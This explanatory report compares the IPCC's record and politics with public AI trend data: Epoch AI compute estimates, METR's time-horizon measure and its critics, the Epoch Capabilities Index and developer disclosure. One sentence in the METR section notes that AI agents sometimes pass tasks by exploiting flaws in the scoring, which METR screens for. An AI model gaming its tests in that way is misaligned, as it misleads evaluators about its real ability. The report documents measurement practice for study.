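| 1990 | Clear detection of a stronger greenhouse effect is unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence on climate |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | They "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Humans "extremely likely" caused more than half of the warming since 1951 |
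| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

In 2013, newspapers mostly reported that the IPCC's certainty about human influence on the climate had risen from 90 to 95 per cent. Common Dreams' *Why is IPCC Report So Certain About the Influence of Humans?* (2013) pointed out that the size of the human share mattered more, because the IPCC's best estimate was that people had caused about all of the warming since 1951. In 2021, the IPCC put human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century at 1.07°C, almost exactly the measured warming.

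The IPCC's 2021 report called human influence on warming "unequivocal", a term that is not on the likelihood scale, as a plain statement of fact. This went further than the last major American assessment, in 2017, which had said "extremely likely", according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC had said that the evidence was not there yet and that it did not expect "unequivocal" detection soon, as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) notes. This suggests that the IPCC did not begin with its conclusion.

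### Did the reports move the treaties?

The dates are consistent with IPCC assessments having led to treaties, but they are weak evidence for it. The IPCC publishes a major report every five to nine years and negotiators meet every year, so some report was bound to precede each treaty. The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990, and that December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on what became the climate convention of 1992. The second report came out in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for rich countries. The fifth report came out in 2013 and 2014, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015.

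Kyoto is fairly weak evidence that IPCC reports move treaties. Governments decided in Berlin in the spring of 1995 to negotiate new limits, months before the IPCC approved the "discernible influence" sentence in its 1995 assessment. In its own history of the reports, IPCC (2007) calls that assessment a key input to the negotiations, and the assessment probably did help after Berlin. In July 1996 the United States cited the science when it first backed binding targets.

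The evidence that the IPCC influenced the Paris Agreement is better. From 2013 to 2015 negotiators held formal sessions with IPCC authors about whether a limit of 2°C was safe enough, and the sessions concluded that it was not. Small island states had been arguing for 1.5°C for years. The agreement aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. *Q&A*, from the specialist climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the 2013–14 assessment has been credited with informing that goal. The islands' diplomacy surely mattered too, but they could cite findings that their opponents had already approved.

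The IPCC's clearest influence on negotiations came after Paris, when governments adopted a finding from a report they had requested. The Paris conference asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which appeared in October 2018. The report found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030, and reach net zero around 2050, to stay near that limit. In Glasgow in 2021, governments wrote the 45 per cent figure into their joint decision, with net zero "around mid-century".

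Even so, governments disagreed over how to receive that report. At the Katowice summit in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" but not the report itself. All four objectors belonged to the IPCC, whose members had approved the summary by consensus two months earlier. That approval kept them from disputing the 45 per cent figure, but it could not make them want to act on it.

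Sceptics about the IPCC's influence think interests like these explain most of what happened. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The 2007 report's conclusions were much more certain than those of earlier reports, and the IPCC shared a Nobel Peace Prize that year, but the Copenhagen summit of 2009 still failed to produce a treaty. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump, although the science did not reverse with each change of president.

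Emissions data also support the sceptics. The world emits roughly two-thirds more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990, and the concentration at Mauna Loa is rising faster than ever. The Green European Journal's *Por qué el IPCC no puede eludir la política de acción climática* cites social scientists who think rigid institutions hold back climate action more than any lack of information. If they are right, a better report would not have changed much.

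Emissions have risen, but they might have risen further without the treaties. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for part of the drop, though nobody can say exactly how much. There is reasonably good evidence that IPCC reports gave negotiators common facts and, in a few cases, specific targets, but much weaker evidence that they changed what governments were willing to pay for.

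### Errors, pressure and bias

The IPCC's best-known error was the claim in its 2007 report on impacts that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. During the review the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but it stayed in the report. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, when it was already under attack over the East Anglia emails.

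In the IPCC's defence, the claim took up one paragraph of a report of more than 900 pages and never reached the summary. But a date that any glacier specialist would have found absurd stayed in the report despite thousands of review comments, so a large review doesn't guarantee that someone with the relevant expertise checks each claim.

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report of August 2010 found that the process had worked well overall but needed stronger management, firmer review editors and stricter handling of sources outside scientific journals. Over the following year, the IPCC rewrote its rules, set up an executive committee and adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC's revised procedures include a protocol for correcting errors and an annex on which literature authors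 may use. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* notes that the guidance on confidence and likelihood also took up the review's recommendations.

The reforms helped but did not prevent every lapse. The Honest Broker's *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., points out that the latest mitigation report relied on a blog post to defend a disputed high-emissions scenario, although IPCC guidance rules out blogs as sources.

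Since at least 1995, critics have accused governments of distorting the summaries. That year's summary was the first to find a human influence on the climate, and afterwards a lead author, Benjamin Santer, revised the corresponding chapter for consistency. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called this a corruption of peer review. The IPCC replied that its rules required such changes, and every later assessment has supported the finding. Still, changing a chapter after its summary does look odd, and the IPCC now lists these "trickle-back" changes in writing.

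A better example of pressure is the April 2014 meeting in Berlin, where governments removed graphs from the mitigation summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some middle-income countries feared that negotiators would use the graphs to demand more cuts. Several authors protested in public. The graphs stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. Governments can delete an awkward finding much more easily than they can insert a false one, because the authors can refuse a sentence that the chapters don't support but can't make governments accept one that they do.

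That defence assumes that IPCC authors act independently of their governments. Crippa and Bayer (2026) doubt this in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. They studied government comments on the draft of the latest mitigation summary and argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the text. Publishing the comments and replies does not remove such a bias, but it made their study possible.

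### Too cautious or too dramatic?

Other critics disagree about which way the reports are biased, and some think they understate the danger. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the graded terms in the 2013 physical science report and called its tone "remarkably conservative", with average confidence only "medium". But caution alone is not a fault, since "medium" may have described the evidence accurately.

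Sea level is a stronger example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of this century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists could not yet model. The report stated this omission, but many readers remembered only the numbers. The 2013 report included some of this effect, and the range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres.

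*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) argues the opposite. The study used language models to compare about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments and from ten large American and British news outlets. Some pairs match a claim in an IPCC Technical Summary, the longer summary for specialists, with its counterpart in the Summary for Policymakers. Others match a claim in the Summary for Policymakers with a news outlet's version. It found a shift towards the more severe end of the evidence at both steps.

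Pielke reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that three language models scored each pair of texts from −2 to +2, where a positive score means that the shorter text puts more emphasis on the severe end of a range. The average shift from the Technical Summary to the Summary for Policymakers was 4 to 13 per cent of the 2-point maximum (about 0.08 to 0.26 points), depending on the assessment, and it peaked in 2007.

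The effect is small but consistent, and Galiani and colleagues say the summaries stayed within the scientific ranges the IPCC had accepted. For example, if a Technical Summary gives a range of 30 to 100 centimetres and the shorter text gives only "up to 100 centimetres", the shorter text is true but one-sided. A minister planning sea walls may well need the upper figure most, so some of the shift could be sensible editing. Printing both ends of the range would still be better.

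Scores from all three models showed the same direction, although one model's scores were lower throughout. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but language models learn from similar text and may rate the same wording as severe. A sample scored by people would help.

Because the study compares one IPCC text with another, it does not rule out that climate scientists play down their findings, although Pielke thinks it "comprehensively refutes" the idea. A Technical Summary could be too cautious about the ice sheets while the shorter summary leaned towards the top of its range. Both groups of critics would then be partly right.

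### More papers than anyone can read

A more basic problem is the growth of the research itself. About 1,000 publications were available for the first assessment, according to The Honest Broker. More than 400,000 appeared during the sixth cycle alone, and the total to consider in the seventh will be more than 1.5 million. The share of the literature that the IPCC cites fell from over 60 per cent in the first assessment to about 20 per cent in the fifth. The three main reports of the sixth together had about 60,000 references, equal to about 15 per cent of that cycle's new publications.

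Authors therefore have to choose what to cite, and their choices can introduce bias. Pielke counted 379 references in one section on tropical cyclones and found that 70 of them (18 per cent) were to papers by five of the chapter's authors. Pielke also complains that the report cited one outlying study of hurricane damage and omitted eight that contradicted it. Some of the eight were Pielke's own, so Pielke has a stake in the complaint, but anyone can check it against the published reference list. Leading experts will naturally cite themselves fairly often, so the 18 per cent doesn't prove bias, but it does suggest that the selection needs clearer rules.

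In February 2026, the IPCC held a workshop in Reading, England, on the use of AI and on systematic reviews, in which researchers fix their search rules in advance. Buck and colleagues warn that AI might summarise papers well but undermine the IPCC's other job of getting people to agree. Hundreds of researchers reach a shared view partly by arguing with each other, and governments might not feel bound by a text that a machine wrote.

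### An American exit and a missing timetable

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. The withdrawal had in effect begun a year earlier, when the administration kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in China and ended a contract that supported the working group on mitigation. American scientists can still take part, because observer organisations such as universities may nominate authors. But the IPCC has lost one of its largest donors, and future summaries will not have American approval, so a later US government could more easily say it never agreed to them.

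The remaining members cannot agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the next one ends at the UN summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three main reports finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They say that a rushed schedule would weaken the science and make it harder for developing countries to take part.

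At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Under all four, the physical science report would come out in April or May 2028. Under two, the impacts and mitigation reports would be out by October 2028, while under the other two, one or both would come out in 2029. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the stocktake will have new findings on damage and on how to cut emissions.

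The objection about haste has some merit. The IPCC selected the authors in August 2025, which leaves them about two years and nine months for the physical science report. Their predecessors had three and a half years, though the pandemic slowed them. A report on cutting emissions that arrives after the stocktake would also suit oil exporters. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Countries would be unlikely to fight for more than two years over a publication date if they thought the reports had no influence.

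The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and it left the IPCC with no budget for 2027. Members agreed a budget online on 4 December, less than a month before the money ran out. They put off the timetable until a March 2027 meeting in Singapore, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the faster schedules now look doubtful.

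Work on the new physical science report is continuing, and experts reviewed its first draft between August and October 2026. The IPCC said in its press release that the new budget would let it continue all its planned work. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the release "misleading" and said the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

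## What public data exist on AI trends, and how are the figures made?

IPCC authors can largely take the temperature record as given, because several groups have spent decades building and checking it. People who assess AI have only a few, much newer data series. The most widely quoted are Epoch AI's figures on training compute and test scores, and METR's on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Both organisations explain their methods in enough detail for readers to repeat the calculations, but readers would have to guess the inputs for many models.

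### Training compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations). If a developer publishes the figure, Epoch AI copies it into its database. Otherwise staff usually calculate it in one of two ways, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. They prefer to count the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, N counts only the parameters in that part.

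When the size or the data are unknown, staff can start from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test, because Meta disclosed the inputs for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

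6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, whose peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used, and utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. Taking 40 per cent gives:

(3.084 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is 16 per cent higher, probably because the chip-hours include work that the other formula leaves out, such as repeating steps after a crash. This is close agreement for a quantity that varies between models by many powers of ten. But all the inputs came from Meta, so the agreement shows only that Meta's figures are consistent with each other, not that they are true.

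Most estimates rest on less complete information. For ImageGPT, an early image model, OpenAI said only that training took roughly 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30 per cent and the number format that a large company would probably have used in 2020, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. MedBERT's developers left out details about their medical language model that could change the estimate by a factor of four.

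The database therefore gives each entry a confidence label, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer disclosed everything, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail, such as the number format, is missing |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Staff had to estimate the training time and the hardware |

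OpenAI has never published the size, data or hardware of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI used second-hand reports about the training time and chips to estimate that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, so the true figure could be about 30 times lower or higher, from about 7 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. The same uncertainty in a carbon dioxide reading of 425 parts per million would give a range of about 14 to 13,000.

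When even second-hand reports about a closed model are scarce, staff can estimate its compute from its test scores. They fit a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the closed model's scores. This is reasonable as a last resort, but it assumes the link between compute and ability that many readers want to use the data to study. Epoch AI tells researchers to leave such entries out of any analysis of that link.

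The long-term trend is much more reliable than the individual entries. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for leading models grows roughly four- to fivefold a year, or more than a millionfold over a decade. A 31-fold error in one model's figure barely affects a trend that steep. But it equals more than two years of growth, so the data are little help in judging which of two closed models from the same year used more compute.

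### Which models count as notable

Journalists and governments often quote how many "notable" AI models each country has produced, and that number depends on Epoch AI's definition. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests: more than 5,000 academic citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or similar historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost at least $1 million in 2023 prices or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the record were $300 million, a model would need to cost at least $3 million to qualify this way. Staff may also add a model they judge equally notable.

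These rules are sensible for a history of AI but awkward for a statistical series, because the cost threshold rises with the record cost and two careful people could disagree about historical importance. The rules also differ between pages. Epoch AI's description of the dataset sets the citation threshold at 1,000, but the documentation sets it at 5,000.

In June 2026 the database held 3,545 models, notable or not. Of these, 1,801 were language models released since 2018, and only 215 models dated from before 2010. Staff try to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser-known models can take months, so a count for the most recent year is provisional. Coverage is probably worse in specialised fields such as audio. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, staff favour the one that used the most compute. The database is therefore better for following the largest models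 than for describing a typical one.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to measure what AI agents can do, whereas compute measures what goes into a model. An agent's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that it completes at a stated success rate.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The easiest, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes, while the hardest take more than a working day. METR times the tasks by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes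 the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For the 29 per cent of tasks with no usable timing, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and people review the suspicious ones. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

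log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) = α ÷ β. When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter time. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

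A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

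A manager would usually want to know about 99% reliability, but METR doesn't report it. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, because the 50% and 80% lines have risen at similar rates.

### Faster doubling and wider error bars

METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced its test suite with a larger one of 228 tasks. The first five rows below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate METR's March correction to its curve fitting. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

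| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
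| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The intervals for the newest models are so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. To find where a success curve crosses 50 per cent, METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent passes nearly every task, the crossing lies beyond the hardest ones, and its estimated position depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, and its website has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

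In November 2026 METR published another update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months.

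The timing of the speed-up is less certain. On the January suite, horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days for models released since 2024. The older suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although METR notes that the new estimate is within the old one's error bars. Growth since 2023 was faster than before on both suites, so the speed-up itself is fairly well supported.

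METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence from inside the company to estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot recompute the estimate as they can the public series.

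### What critics say about the METR chart

METR's chart has been unusually influential for a benchmark. Forecasters extrapolate from it, and many people share it as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Several critics have therefore examined how METR makes it.

The human times are a weakness because METR treats each one as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. METR (2026), however, estimated in March that noise in the human times might inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for it could lower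 them by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 per cent. The slope of the chart is therefore more reliable than the height of any point on it.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress after GPT-4 look less impressive than it does on METR's chart. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, and their curve is close to METR's assumption for longer tasks, which matter more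 for current models.

Other critics accept the numbers but doubt that they describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's, which was about nine minutes. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easily checked kind in METR's original suite.

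METR had made a similar point on its website, where it says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which depends on colleagues, context and goals that nobody can score automatically. It compares the task conditions to those a new hire or contractor faces, and doesn't claim that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. The November update added some tasks that need judgement, including designing an evaluation that METR could use itself, but staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough. This supports Naam's warning about forecasts more than the claim that the chart is wrong, since a series can accurately measure performance on one kind of task without predicting performance on another.

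METR has also defended the exponential trend, which fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It sees no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that a co-author of the original paper has publicly answered critics of the method and argued that the central findings hold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

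A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Weak models all score near zero, strong models all score near 100 per cent, and the scores separate models only in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one scale to get around this. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

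C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The score depends on the difference between them, and α sets how sharply it rises with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 100 per cent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent.

To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for which the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent. A future model one unit above GPT-5 would score 97 per cent, only four points more, because GPT-5's score is already close to the maximum. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 3 and the same α, the same one-unit increase would raise the score from 41 to 66 per cent.

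If two models were tested on different benchmarks, they can still be compared through other models tested on both. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual scores.

By this measure, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI later found that progress on the published index had almost doubled since about April 2024, from around 8 points a year to around 15. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the pace had roughly doubled again since October 2025.

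Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's and found a simple link:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, which is between the 138 minutes on METR's older suite and the 214 minutes on its January suite. The fit explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The agreement between the two measures is encouraging because they use mostly different tests and entirely different statistics. But models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so two measures could agree well even if both missed the same weakness.

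To make scores easier to read, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). For each benchmark, the index takes a model's best score across different settings. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best, but a model tested in more ways gets more chances at a high score.

Ho and colleagues agree with the common criticism that no single number can describe a model's abilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average.

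By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index. Epoch AI, which makes the index, gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch has therefore reached much the same conclusion about benchmarks as Naam.

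### The AI Index, revenue and costs

Many people see these figures in the AI Index, an annual report that Stanford University has published since 2017. It covers investment, jobs, laws and public opinion as well as computing, and takes most of its data from other organisations. For example, its investment figures come from the data company Quid, and its figures on job adverts come from Lightcast.

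The AI Index relies heavily on Epoch AI for its data on AI models. The 2025 edition reported that American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions 3. Those counts came from Epoch AI's database, as did the charts of parameters, training compute and power use. A government report that cites both the AI Index and Epoch AI on these subjects is therefore using a single source, though it may appear to have two.

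Stanford and Epoch AI also worked together on the cost of training. The 2024 AI Index put the computing cost of GPT-4 at $78 million, based on the price of renting the chips. Epoch AI researchers reached about $40 million by counting only energy and the share of the chips' value that the training run used up. Both figures are defensible, but they measure different things, so mixing them in one series would create a false jump. Using the lower-cost method, the researchers found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. They calculated costs from chips and training time, so any error in those inputs carries over.

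Revenue is easier to define than ability, but AI companies often quote it in a misleading form. "Annualised" revenue is usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $1 billion in June would quote $12 billion, even if it took in only $7 billion over the previous year. Epoch AI's public dataset on AI companies relies heavily on company statements and press reports. Audited accounts are better evidence, but they come out later and rarely separate the costs of training models and running them.

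### How the series compare with a thermometer record

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, has compared METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the graph of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, and hopes METR's chart could alert the world to AI risk in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian object that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that instruments measure directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. Global temperature is also a statistical estimate, so this difference alone doesn't show that the comparison fails. The AI series are weaker than the climate record for more specific reasons.

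A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but AI capability has no such unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that without one, we can tell that a new model is better but not whether it was a big step or a small one. The Epoch Capabilities Index has two fixed points, as Celsius once did with freezing and boiling water, but its fixed points are commercial products. METR's scale has the considerable advantage of a real unit, the minute of human work. But its January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Most human times in the November suite are also estimates. The scale is therefore least well calibrated at the top, where the newest models are.

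A task's measured length can also change with the tools people use to complete it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let the professionals who timed some of its hardest machine-learning tasks use AI assistance. As AI tools improve, people using them will finish the same tasks faster, so timing an unchanged task again would give a shorter length.

The same series is also hard to keep continuous. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it ran several models on both systems to compare them, much as a weather service runs an old and a new thermometer side by side. But it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its older record. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, so METR could not retest them the way NOAA can recall a gas cylinder and measure it again.

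Revisions can also change a trend, although the correction to Keeling's record hardly changed his. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. Epoch AI changes its definitions too, but it publishes the dates of the changes. Its *Changelog* shows, for instance, that the confidence labels have referred to 90 per cent ranges only since June 2024.

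Several groups calculate global temperature separately, but nobody maintains a full equivalent of METR's series. The closest is WeirdML, which covers models from June 2023 to February 2026 and uses an AI model to estimate how long its tasks take people. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and concluded that the resulting horizons depend on the tasks chosen and the people used for comparison. General rankings of models have more alternatives, as other organisations combine benchmarks or collect users' votes. The AI Index cannot serve as a check on the training compute figures because it uses the same database.

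The comparison with climate science is strongest on access to data. METR publishes its analysis code and the result of each run, so critics could recalculate the time horizons from scratch, much as the Muir Russell review did with temperature. But METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, for the good reason that this helps keep them out of the material that companies train on. Climate science never needed this precaution, because publishing a thermometer reading doesn't change it. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, although its high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate.

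Outsiders can therefore check METR's calculations much more easily than its measurements. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data. Anyone can copy and reuse Epoch AI's database for free, with credit. But developers of closed models don't disclose the numbers of parameters, tokens and chip-hours, so Epoch AI doesn't have those figures to share.

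## What do AI companies keep private, and what must they disclose?

Epoch AI has to estimate numbers that developers know exactly. A company that trains a model knows which chips it used and for how long, what data it trained the model on, and how the model did on tests the company never published. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that developers know important facts about their systems that governments and researchers do not.

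Both international assessments describe the problem. Bengio and colleagues write that developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems that arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests. Outsiders can't get this information by repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, the Muir Russell team rebuilt the land temperature curve in two days from public files.

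According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, undergo independent assessment to a common standard. The Panel concludes that without a similar system for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

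### The transparency index

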